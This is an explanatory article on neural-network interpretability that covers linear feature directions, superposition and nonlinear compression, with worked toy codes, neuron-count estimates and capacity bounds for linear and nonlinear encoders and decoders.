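# Nonlinear compression of features in neural networks, and why interpretability assumes linear directions

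## What linear features, superposition and nonlinear compression are

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Most of their methods assume that each property the network tracks has its own fixed direction in the space of those numbers, so that a single weighted sum can measure it. A good deal of evidence supports this assumption, but it isn't mathematically necessary. A network could in principle use its nonlinear operations to encode several properties in the same few numbers so that no weighted sum can separate them, which is called nonlinear compression. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues took linear directions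 as their working assumption, then considered in an appendix what a network without them would look like.

### Activation vectors and features

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input. If the list has d numbers, it is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction in that space is also a list of d numbers, but it stays the same for every input. The dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, measures how far the activation vector extends along that direction.

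In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the activation vectors of most interest are those in the residual stream. The model keeps one vector, typically thousands of numbers long, at each position in the text. Every layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the initial encoding of the word or word fragment plus the updates from all earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sum term by term. Attention heads supply some of the updates by moving information between positions. Blocks of neurons supply the rest, working on one position at a time. Each neuron takes the dot product of the vector with its own weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative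 numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, treated as a number that gives its strength. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. A good representation of it should reveal that the text is about tennis, that it mentions each player, that the event took place in England and that the win was decisive. The number m of such features across all possible texts is far larger than d, but the features are sparse, meaning that only a small number k of them are active in any single text.

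No existing definition of "feature" settles every case. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A representation is linear when the activation vector h is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

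h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. Doubling a feature's value doubles its contribution, and the contribution is the same whatever other features are present.

Features themselves need not be linear functions of the input. Whether a headline reports a decisive victory, for example, is not a linear function of its words, and a network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to determine it. Elhage and colleagues state that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input and that only the map from features to activation vectors is linear. They add that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. A layer that stores the square of a quantity represents the square linearly but the quantity itself nonlinearly. Unless we restrict what counts as a feature, the claim of linearity is nearly empty, because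 we can always call the coordinates of the activation vector features.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features in this linear way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit *Toy Models of Superposition* with making the term popular. A search found five papers using it up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The survey adopts Smith's (2024) distinction between a weak form, in which networks store many of their features as directions, and a strong form, in which they store all or nearly all of them that way. (Smith's own wording is "some" and "all".) The weak form is very hard to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict it. A single clear counterexample would refute the strong form as Smith words it, and researchers have proposed several, though it is disputed whether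 they succeed. Nonlinear compression bears mainly on the strong form, because a network could use it for some of its features and still satisfy the weak one.

### Three features in two dimensions

The sum above puts no limit on the number of directions, so a linear code can have more features than dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Take three features with values of zero or more, and give them directions in a plane at 120° to one another:

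a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Taking the dot product of this vector with each feature's direction gives readouts of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Features 2 and 3 are absent, so their nonzero readouts are false signals, called interference. Here the interference is negative, so applying a ReLU to each readout removes it and recovers all three feature values exactly, however strong feature 1 is.

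With two features active, the ReLU recovers the right ones, but at half their strength. With all three equally active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when no features are active, so no decoder can tell all three from none.

| Feature values | Activation vector | Dot products | After ReLU | Subtract the smallest, then multiply by 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
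| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last column shows a better decoder. Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to every feature leaves the activation vector unchanged. If at least one feature is always absent, the decoder can recover the one or two active features exactly by subtracting the smallest of the three dot products from all of them and rescaling. Finding the smallest is a nonlinear step, and some nonlinear step is unavoidable. Any direction whose dot product with a₂ and a₃ is zero also has a dot product of zero with a₁, so a linear readout unaffected by features 2 and 3 is also unaffected by feature 1.

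In general the readout need not use the feature's own direction. If bᵢ is the direction used for reading feature i, the result is

bᵢ·h = (bᵢ·aᵢ)zᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (bᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the directions aᵢ can overlap without causing interference. For example, if "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the two directions are only 45° apart, but reading "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1) gives both values with no interference. Each reading direction only needs to be close to perpendicular to the other features' storing directions. When there are more features than dimensions, they can't all be exactly perpendicular in this way.

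A linear representation is in superposition when it has more features than dimensions. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, because features that are rarely active together rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn it in training. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Comparable networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

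Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition would explain this, but so would features whose directions don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. This involves no compression, because there are still two neurons for two features.

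### Linear and nonlinear codes, linear and nonlinear decoders

The three-feature example is a linear code that a linear decoder can't read accurately. Garg and colleagues base their analysis on this difference between encoding and decoding, splitting the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that other researchers have often treated as equivalent. The first, linear representation, is that the network encodes features in its activation vector as a sum of fixed directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that one dot product per feature is enough to recover that feature's value to within a stated error.

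In an even smaller example, Shi and colleagues store two features in one dimension as h = z₁ − z₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. One ReLU applied to h and another applied to −h recover both features, except when both are active and cancel. If p is 5%, this decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature, and the figure approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear readout accounts for exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are. A researcher who tried only linear readouts could easily conclude that the layer held neither feature properly. The survey calls cases like this "non-linear superposition", a term it takes from earlier work. The name can be confusing, because the code is linear and only the decoder is nonlinear.

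A nonlinear code maps feature values to activations nonlinearly. A feature's contribution may depend on which other features are active, or may jump abruptly as the feature's value rises smoothly, so no set of fixed directions reproduces the activation vector. Nonlinear compression uses such a code to fit more information into the same number of dimensions.

| | Linear decoder: one dot product per feature | Nonlinear decoder |
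|---|---|---|
| **Linear code:** a sum of fixed directions | Features on perpendicular directions, or superposition with interference small enough to tolerate | Superposition read through a ReLU, or by a search for the sparsest set of features that fits |
| **Nonlinear code:** no fixed directions for the given features | A layer that holds z₁, z₂ and also their product z₁z₂: dot products still recover z₁ and z₂ | Nonlinear compression: two features share one number, and separating them takes nonlinear steps |

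In the layer that also holds a product, a linear probe would recover z₁ perfectly, although the activation vector is not a sum of one direction for z₁ and one for z₂. So whether a linear readout succeeds or fails does not establish whether the code is linear. If we count the product as a third feature, the code becomes linear again, which is another instance of the renaming problem. This layer compresses nothing because it uses an extra dimension for the product.

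Compressed sensing recovers a mostly-zero list of numbers from a small number of weighted sums by searching for the sparsest list that fits them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to recover features from neural activations. When a network projects many features into fewer dimensions, a flat boundary between "feature present" and "feature absent" need not stay flat, so a linear classifier can fail even when the code is linear. Sparse coding, which runs a new search for each input, can still recover the features if it has the right directions to search with. The paper's results suggest that finding those directions is the main obstacle in practice.

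### What rests on the answer

The standard tools of interpretability all rely on linear directions. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a feature from activation vectors. When a linear probe fails, the feature may be absent, encoded linearly but with too much interference, or encoded nonlinearly, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to the activation vector to change what the model does. Lee and colleagues recount a well-known case in which researchers increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and its output shifted towards the topic of the bridge. The added vector has the same meaning for every input if the code is linear, but in a nonlinear code it could increase one feature in one context and distort a different one in the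 next.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, without anyone naming the features beforehand. It computes which directions are active using dot products followed by a nonlinear function, typically a ReLU, so it can filter out some interference. But its output is always a sum of fixed directions, so it can represent a nonlinear code only by piecing it together from them. In a comment published alongside the web version of Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported an early test on artificial data in which an SAE found almost exactly the features they had put in. They had built the data as sparse combinations of features, so the test shows that the method can work when that assumption is true, but not whether it is true of a real network. Their first attempt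 on a small language model was inconclusive.

Elhage and colleagues did not expect networks to use nonlinear compression widely, though they said this was partly intuition. Their appendix gives an example of such compression, a formula that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number.

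## A worked code that stores two numbers in one

The formula in the appendix takes two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and less than 1, and packs them into a single number t in the same range:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Here Z is a whole number chosen in advance, and ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. The code divides the range of t into Z equal segments. The value of ⌊Zx⌋ determines the segment, and y determines the position inside it.

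If Z = 3, x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, then Zx is 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so t = (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. Multiplying t by 3 to decode it gives 1.8. The whole part, 1, means x is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the best guess is the midpoint, 0.5. The fractional part, 0.8, is y.

The decoder returned both numbers exactly, but x was exact only by chance. With the same y, x = 0.35 also gives t = 0.6, so the decoder would again return 0.5 for x. The code keeps y in full and only a coarse version of x. Elhage and colleagues describe this as splitting the floating-point precision of t between the two numbers.

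The renaming problem from the previous section applies here too. If q is x rounded down to a multiple of 1/Z, then t = q + y/Z, which is a linear code for q and y. Rounding is the encoder's only nonlinear step. If x took only the values 0, 1/3 and 2/3, rounding would change nothing, and this would be an ordinary linear code that needs a nonlinear decoder.

### Error compared with linear codes

Suppose x and y are independent and uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. We measure a code's error by adding the squared errors in x and y and averaging over inputs. To compare the codes, we only need the fact that a number spread evenly over an interval of width w has variance w²/12.

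One linear option is to store x and drop y. The decoder's best estimate of y is then always 0.5, and the squared error, summed over both numbers, averages 1/12, or about 0.083. Another option is to store the average of x and y and return it for both. Each number is then off by half the difference between them, so the summed squared error is (x − y)²/2. Since (x − y)² averages 1/6, this error also averages 1/12. Both codes lose half of the total variance.

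The nonlinear code recovers y exactly. It narrows x to an interval of width 1/Z and returns the midpoint, so its error is 1/(12Z²). At Z = 3 that is 1/108, or about 0.009, which is one ninth of the linear codes' error.

A nonlinear decoder barely helps a linear code here, although it can sometimes make one work well. Among all weighted sums of x and y, each with the best possible decoder, x + y/3 has the lowest error, about 0.077. This sum is the Z = 3 code without the rounding, so the rounding step accounts for nearly all of the gain.

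### Replacing the jumps with ramps

Rounding down and taking the fractional part are both discontinuous, but a network of ReLU neurons can only compute continuous functions. Elhage and colleagues therefore replace each jump with a steep straight ramp of width ε. They report that, for uniform x and y, the code still beats both linear options with ε as large as 0.1 and Z as small as 3.

The loss comes from the ramps, where the smoothed staircase takes values between whole numbers. Each ramp is centred on its boundary, and its width is measured along x. At x = 1/3, halfway up the first ramp, the staircase gives 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. If y = 0.8, then t = (0.5 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.43. The decoder multiplies t by 3 to get 1.3 and returns the fractional part, 0.3, which is off by 0.5. Averaged over a ramp, the mean squared error in y is 1/6, the same as guessing y at random.

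At Z = 3, the two ramps of width 0.1 cover 20% of the values of x, which adds 0.2 × 1/6, or about 0.033, to the error. The total error is about 0.043 if the decoder is exact and about 0.05 if the decoder's jumps also become ramps of width 0.1. Both are well under 0.083, which agrees with the published finding.

The same calculation shows that more segments don't always help:

| Segments Z | Error with perfect jumps | Error with encoder ramps of width 0.1 |
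|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.086 |

Every extra segment adds a ramp, and at this width the code does worse than a linear one by the time Z reaches 6. A network would need steeper ramps, and therefore larger weights, to benefit from a larger Z.

The published comparison gives 3 as the smallest useful Z, although Z = 2 does better in the table. The choice of decoder may explain the discrepancy. If the decoder returns the lower edge of the segment instead of the midpoint, the error in x is 1/(3Z²), which at Z = 2 is 1/12, the same as for the linear codes.

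### Noise and boundary crossings

Anything else that the network writes along the direction of t acts as noise. Here is what happens to the example, where t should be 0.6:

| Noise added to t | Value decoded | Decoded x (true value 0.5) | Decoded y (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

The small disturbance doesn't change x but shifts y by 0.06, because decoding multiplies the noise by Z. The larger one pushes t past the boundary at 2/3. The decoder then picks the wrong segment for x and reads y from the wrong end of that segment, so it gets both numbers wrong.

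Even noise as small as 0.02 raises the total error from 0.009 to about 0.05. It pushes t over a boundary for only about 4% of inputs, but those inputs account for over nine tenths of the increase. At a noise level of roughly 0.036, the code is no better than storing x alone.

Communications engineers have studied nearly the same code and have a remedy for this problem. In *Zero-Delay Joint Source-Channel Coding for a Bivariate Gaussian on a Gaussian MAC*, Floor, Kim and colleagues (2011) consider two transmitters whose signals add together, along with noise, before reaching one receiver. One transmitter rounds its number to evenly spaced levels. The other clips its number to a limited range and shrinks it to fit between the levels. The receiver finds the nearest level, subtracts it and scales up what remains. They analyze the gradual error that noise causes within a segment separately from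 the large "anomalous" error that occurs when the receiver picks the wrong level.

Floor and colleagues leave an empty gap between neighbouring segments to make anomalous errors rare. This also works on the Z = 3 code. Squeezing y into the middle 80% of its segment leaves a gap of about 0.067 around each boundary, so noise of 0.02 can no longer cause a crossing. The noise now shifts y by 0.075 instead of 0.06, but the total error falls from about 0.05 to 0.015. The gaps also make the decoder's ramps harmless, as long as each ramp fits inside a gap. They don't help with the encoder's ramps, because x has no gaps.

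With independent sources, their rounding scheme came within 2 to 3 decibels of the theoretical limit, an error about 1.6 to 2 times the lowest possible, and clearly beat linear transmission. But if the two numbers have correlation ρ, a linear code is optimal up to a signal-to-noise ratio of ρ/(1 − ρ²). This threshold is zero for independent numbers and nearly 10 at ρ = 0.95, and for identical numbers a linear code is always optimal. Features that tend to rise and fall together would therefore be poor candidates for this kind of packing. *Zero-Delay Joint Source-Channel Coding for a Multivariate Gaussian on a Gaussian MAC* (Floor, Kim and colleagues, 2014) extends the scheme to any number of sources and shows that it always overtakes the linear code once the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

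Unlike these separate transmitters, a network layer receives x and y together. *Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Analog Point-to-Point Communications* (Floor and Ramstad, 2009) analyses that case geometrically. Each pair (x, y) is a point in a square, and t is a position along a curve drawn through the square. Encoding moves the point to the nearest place on the curve, and decoding uses t to find that place's coordinates. A longer curve passes closer to every point, which reduces the encoding error, but the same noise in t then moves the decoded point farther across the square, which increases the decoding error.

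For independent, normally distributed numbers, no code can get the average error below the variance divided by √(1 + SNR), where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At an SNR of 99, that limit is a tenth of the variance. A linear code can't get below half the variance, however weak the noise is. Floor and Ramstad add that a code can reach the limit only by packing very many numbers together, so a two-into-one code always falls somewhat short.

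In this picture the Z = 3 code is three vertical lines, at x = 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. As t increases, the point moves up each line and then jumps to the bottom of the next. If the middle line runs downwards instead, crossing between lines causes much less error in y, because the neighbouring ends of the lines have the same y. For example, x = 0.5 and y = 0.8 then give t = 0.4. Noise of −0.08 moves t across a boundary to 0.32, and the decoder returns x = 0.17 and y = 0.96. The error in x is as large as before, but y is off by 0.16 instead of 0.76. The encoder has to do more, however, since it must add y on some segments and subtract it on others.

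### How many neurons it takes

Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons for doubting that networks use such codes widely. One concerns computing with packed values, and another concerns learning the code in training. The third is that the code probably needs too many neurons to be worthwhile. They estimate 12 neurons per segment, so the code starts to beat linear compression only at 36 neurons, counting both compression and decompression.

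Their estimate relies on a general rule that each straight piece of a function takes two neurons. They don't break down the 12 neurons per segment, but the figure matches three functions (one to pack, one to unpack x and one to unpack y), each with a flat and a steep piece per segment, at two neurons per piece.

That rule is generous. For a function of one variable made of p straight pieces, Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, prove that a network with one hidden layer needs at least p − 1 ReLUs and never more than p. The smoothed staircase at Z = 3 has five pieces, three flat and two steep, so it needs at least four. Four are also enough, because two ReLUs make one step:

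step(x) = [ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − ε)] / ε

Below a, both terms are zero. Between a and a + ε, only the first is active, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Above a + ε, the two slopes cancel and the output stays at 1.

The decoder can compute both outputs from the same four neurons, using different outgoing weights for each. If S is the staircase computed from t, the decoded x is (S + ½)/3 and the decoded y is 3t − S.

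A transformer's residual stream suits this well. Suppose it holds x along one direction and y along another, and ignore the rescaling that most transformers apply before each block. Four neurons compute the staircase from x and add it to y's direction, which then holds 3t. A fifth neuron subtracts x from x's direction, freeing it for other use. In a later block, four neurons recompute the staircase from 3t. Subtracting the staircase from 3t restores y. Adding a third of the staircase, plus a constant, to a free direction restores the coarse x.

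That makes nine neurons in all. The staircases alone take eight, and a network without a residual stream would need ten, because it would use one neuron to carry y through the encoder and another to carry t through the decoder. This count of 8 to 10 is about a quarter of the published estimate, but it does not come from the paper and shows only that suitable weights exist. With two segments, the same design takes five neurons, and its error with perfect jumps is a quarter of the linear codes' error.

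A common transformer design has four neurons in each block for every dimension of the residual stream. At nine neurons per pair, packing the numbers in pairs to free half the dimensions would take 2.5 neurons per dimension in one block, and unpacking them would take 2 per dimension in a later block. This would use over half of the first block's neurons and half of the second's, which could be justified if the freed space stays useful across many layers. Under the 36-neuron estimate, split evenly between packing and unpacking, each stage would need more neurons than two whole blocks have.

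Adding layers can reduce the number of neurons further when there are many segments. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a construction that uses two ReLUs to stretch the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and fold it in half. Repeating the fold n times produces a zigzag with at least 2ⁿ straight pieces. This zigzag recovers y in the back-and-forth code. Ten layers with 20 neurons in total could decode y from 1,024 segments, while one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 under Arora and colleagues' bound.

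But *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that this advantage disappears if we measure a network by the size of its weights instead of its number of neurons. For zigzags of this kind, the required weight size grows exponentially with the number of folds, whatever the depth. Noise also limits the benefit, since a zigzag with 1,024 segments multiplies any noise in t by 1,024. The useful values of Z are probably small in a noisy residual stream, and for small Z a single layer doesn't need many neurons anyway.

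### Dense and sparse features

The objection has stronger parts than the neuron count. Elhage and colleagues note that their comparison uses one dimension and features that are always active, which is a degenerate case for superposition. Superposition works much better with sparse features in many dimensions. They suspect that it also scales better in large models, but allow that nonlinear compression might be competitive.

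Even in one dimension, sparsity affects which code has the lower error. Suppose x and y are each uniform between 0 and 1 with probability p, and zero otherwise. The linear code x − y from the previous section needs no neurons to encode and fails only when both features are active, so its average error is p²/3. The three-segment code makes errors whenever x is active. Even with perfect jumps and a decoder that returns zero for the lowest segment, its average error is about p/54. The linear code therefore has the lower error when p is below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the linear code has less than a fifth of the three-segment code's error.

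## How many features each kind of code can hold

The formula in the previous section packed two features into one number. A language model layer has thousands of dimensions and may hold a very large number of features, so it is more useful to ask how many dimensions d a code needs for m features when at most k are active at once. Theorists usually answer this only up to a constant factor. "Order k log m" means k log m times some number that doesn't depend on k or m. The examples in this section use a million features, with 50 active, and a 4,096-dimensional activation vector.

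### Linear codes with a nonlinear decoder

For this combination, Garg and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing. Candès, Tao, Donoho and others showed in 2006 that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover any k active features and their values exactly. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the activation vector, the decoder selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

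In the earlier example with three features in a plane, the activation vector (1, 0) could come from the feature values 1, 0, 0, but also from 2, 1, 1 or 3, 2, 2. The list 1, 0, 0 has the smallest sum. If feature values can't be negative, searching for the list with the smallest sum gives the same result as subtracting the smallest dot product from all three and rescaling.

With enough dimensions, randomly chosen directions almost always keep every combination of a few features close to its original length, so two different sparse lists can't produce the same activation vector. There are at least (m/k)ᵏ ways to choose the k active features from m, and the directions must preserve lengths for all of them. The chance of failing on any one choice shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions d grows, so d must grow with the logarithm of the number of choices, which is roughly k log(m/k).

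With perfect arithmetic, 2k dimensions would be enough and the logarithm would be unnecessary. For almost any set of directions in 2k dimensions, every 2k of them are linearly independent, so no two lists with k active features share an activation vector. The extra dimensions are needed to tolerate errors. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) considers lists with k large values and many small ones, and requires the decoder's total error to stay within a constant multiple of the sum of the small values. Every linear code then needs order k log(m/k) dimensions, even if the code is chosen at random and the decoder only has to succeed three times out of four on each input. Because this limit is on information, unlimited computing power doesn't help the decoder (*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, lecture notes, 2015).

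For a fixed code, the proof compares volumes. It starts with a large collection of sparse lists that all differ substantially, and groups each list with the slightly disturbed versions that the decoder must tolerate. The code maps each group to a region of d-dimensional space. No two regions can overlap, because the decoder would have to give two different answers for a point in both. The regions all have the same shape and fit inside a copy of that shape that is a constant number of times wider, so there can be at most (constant)ᵈ of them. Therefore d must be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of lists.

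### Linear codes read by dot products

One dot product per feature can't carry out such a search, so a linear readout needs more dimensions. Garg and colleagues require every readout to be within ε of the true value on every input with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. They proved that order k² log m dimensions are enough for this and order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary, with constants that depend on ε. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with d. But doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions required, whereas with a nonlinear decoder it roughly doubles them.

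The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough gives each feature a random direction with entries ±1/√d and uses that same direction to read the feature. Each direction has length 1, so the readout includes the feature's full value. The dot product of two different directions is an average of d random signs, which is typically about 1/√d in size. If all of these dot products are below ε/k, then k active features add at most ε of interference to any readout. Getting 1/√d below ε/k takes order k²/ε² dimensions, and the factor log m ensures that the bound holds for all of the roughly m²/2 pairs of features.

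An error below 0.5 is just enough to tell a feature at full strength from an absent one. To keep the error that low with 50 of a million features active, this construction needs about 553,000 dimensions, which is not much better than giving each feature its own dimension. With 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees correct readouts only when at most four features are active.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because a feature's storing and reading directions can differ. Garg and colleagues even construct a code in which all the storing directions nearly coincide, all the reading directions nearly coincide, and each feature's storing direction is nearly perpendicular to its own reading direction, yet every readout is accurate. So it isn't enough to show that a space has room for only so many nearly perpendicular directions. They work instead with an m × m table whose entry in row i and column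 j is the amount that feature j, at full strength, adds to the readout of feature i. The argument has four steps:

1. The diagonal entries are close to 1. Since every readout passes through d dimensions, the table has at most d linearly independent rows.
2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have many independent rows. If d is too small, then any group of m/(4k + 1) features must include a pair in which one adds more than ε/k, positive or negative, to the other's readout.
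3. If every group of that size contains such a pair, there must be many pairs. Turán's theorem, a result about how many links a network needs before certain patterns become unavoidable, gives the number. It implies that at least 2k features each interfere this strongly with the readout of some single feature.
4. At least k of those 2k features push the readout the same way. Activating these k together moves it by more than ε, which contradicts the requirement.

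A real neuron also adds a bias and applies an activation function, but this barely helps. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent, where each readout only has to fall on the correct side of its threshold. An increasing activation function preserves the order of its inputs, so it can only separate cases that a threshold on the dot product would already separate. In the three-feature example, the ReLU removed false readouts of −0.5, but a threshold could also have distinguished −0.5 from 1. Neither can remove positive interference as strong as a real signal.

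### Worst cases and typical inputs

The quadratic scaling comes from inputs on which k features all push one readout the same way. Such inputs exist but are extremely rare when directions are random. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 1/64 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. If an input activates 50 features without regard to these signs, most of their contributions cancel, and the interference in a typical readout is about √50/64, or 0.11. But 50 features deliberately chosen from the million to add the most to one readout would together add about 3.2, more than three times a real signal.

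A worst-case guarantee has to cover the adversary's choice. A high-probability guarantee is allowed to fail on it, and Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows how much this saves. Fix any set of k active features, then draw all m directions at random and read each feature with its own direction. The interference now grows with √k instead of k. Without other noise, which the full theorem also covers, every readout is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

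d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

So on the order of k log m dimensions are enough for m features when k are active at once. With 50 active features out of a million, a 99% chance of keeping every readout within 0.5 of its true value takes about 7,600 dimensions instead of 553,000. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula allows 26 active features instead of 4.

Even this formula is conservative. Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, with up to 24 active features out of up to 4,096, and found that treating the interference as normally distributed predicts the failure rate closely when failures are rare. By the same approximation, if 50 out of a million features are active at full strength in 4,096 dimensions, a threshold of 0.6 would produce at least one error among the million readouts for about 3% of inputs.

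The theorem's probability includes the random draw of the directions, but a trained network has fixed directions and varying inputs. If each active set fails for at most 1% of draws, averaging over inputs shows that at least 90% of draws give directions that fail on no more than 10% of inputs. This assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together, and training may well relate them. In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which strengthens both readouts when they occur together. But "Christmas in July" would then tend to produce a false signal for "December". Vompa also calls the link between these bounds and real language models speculative.

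For detecting which features are present on typical inputs, the high-probability bound removes most of the apparent advantage of nonlinear decoding. The remaining difference between k log m and k log(m/k) is small, with logarithms of 13.8 and 9.9 in the example. Nonlinear decoding still has a large advantage when the features' strengths matter. The number of dimensions that dot products need grows with 1/ε², so reading every strength to within 0.1 instead of 0.5 takes 25 times as many, or about 191,000. Compressed sensing has no such factor, and without noise it recovers the strengths exactly. It also works on the rare combinations of features for which dot products fail.

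### Nonlinear codes read by dot products

Garg and colleagues leave open how many features a nonlinear code could hold if each feature must still be readable with one dot product. Research on document retrieval answers a version of this question. A retrieval system assigns a vector to every document and every query, and returns the documents whose dot products with the query exceed a threshold. If we treat the query as an activation vector and the documents as reading directions, retrieving the right k documents is the same problem as detecting the right k features. The designer can choose each query vector freely, which corresponds to an encoder with no restrictions. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies how many dimensions this takes. The paper covers only retrieval, but the same mathematics applies to features.

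If any correct separation counts, however slight, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of features with k active at a time. The construction, from 1985, gives each feature its own point t on a line and reads that feature with the direction (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ). The dot product of this direction with the activation vector is the value at t of a polynomial whose coefficients are the vector's entries. The encoder only needs a polynomial that is positive at the k active points and negative at all the others. Such a polynomial needs to change sign at most 2k times, so degree 2k is enough.

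This separation is useless in practice because the guaranteed margin is too small. The margin is the distance between the threshold and the nearest readout when all vectors have length 1. For k = 50 active features out of m = 1,000,000, Bangachev and colleagues' analysis of the construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻⁶³⁰. The largest margin possible in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k), or 0.07 here. They prove that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient for a margin within a constant factor of that maximum.

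Perpendicular directions in a linear code would give the same margin, so a nonlinear encoder can't make the readouts any clearer. But by correcting for interference in advance, it can keep them this clear for every active set in far fewer dimensions than the nearly k² log m that a linear code needs. Bangachev and colleagues adapt a result of Candès and Tao to show that, with order k log(m/k) dimensions, the encoder can make every active feature's readout exactly equal its value, while no absent feature's readout exceeds a quarter of the active features' root-mean-square strength.

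Vompa tested a related scheme numerically. The encoder still adds up fixed directions, but it adjusts the multipliers to suit whichever features are active. For example, if interference would reduce a readout from 1 to 0, the encoder can raise that feature's multiplier from 1 to 2. Each adjustment disturbs the other readouts, so the encoder has to optimize all the multipliers together. The scheme recovered the active features better than ordinary linear encoding did with the same kind of readout. The resulting code is nonlinear, but a linear probe would read it well.

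### The index-storing code

For comparison, Do Ba and colleagues use a simple code that is possible when the encoder and decoder are unrestricted. It numbers all m features, then stores the k largest values along with their indices. For 50 active features this takes 100 numbers, however long the full list is. The encoder discards the small values before storing anything, which a linear code can't do because it adds up all m values regardless of size. They conclude that linear compression inherently requires storing more numbers, by a factor of log(m/k).

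This count is misleading because it assumes that one number can hold any index exactly. An index between 1 and 1,000,000 takes 20 bits, so storing it would take three 8-bit numbers, each of which has only 256 possible values. If numbers had unlimited precision, far fewer than 100 would be enough. We could label the features 000000 to 999999 and write the 50 active labels one after another as the decimal places of a single number. The packing formula in the previous section uses the same idea on a smaller scale.

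A linear code can use unlimited precision too. If feature i adds 2⁻ⁱ when it is present, a single number with a million binary digits records exactly which features are active. Do Ba and colleagues also found a less extreme example. If the disturbances are random instead of worst-case, and small enough, a linear code with order k dimensions can identify the active set with high probability from a collection of well-separated candidates. The logarithmic factor disappears because the decoder relies on finer differences in each dimension.

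The index-storing code is also fragile, as Vompa points out. A small error in a stored index makes the decoder output a different feature, which may be unrelated to the correct one. In a linear code, a small error in the activation vector causes a proportionally small error in the readouts.

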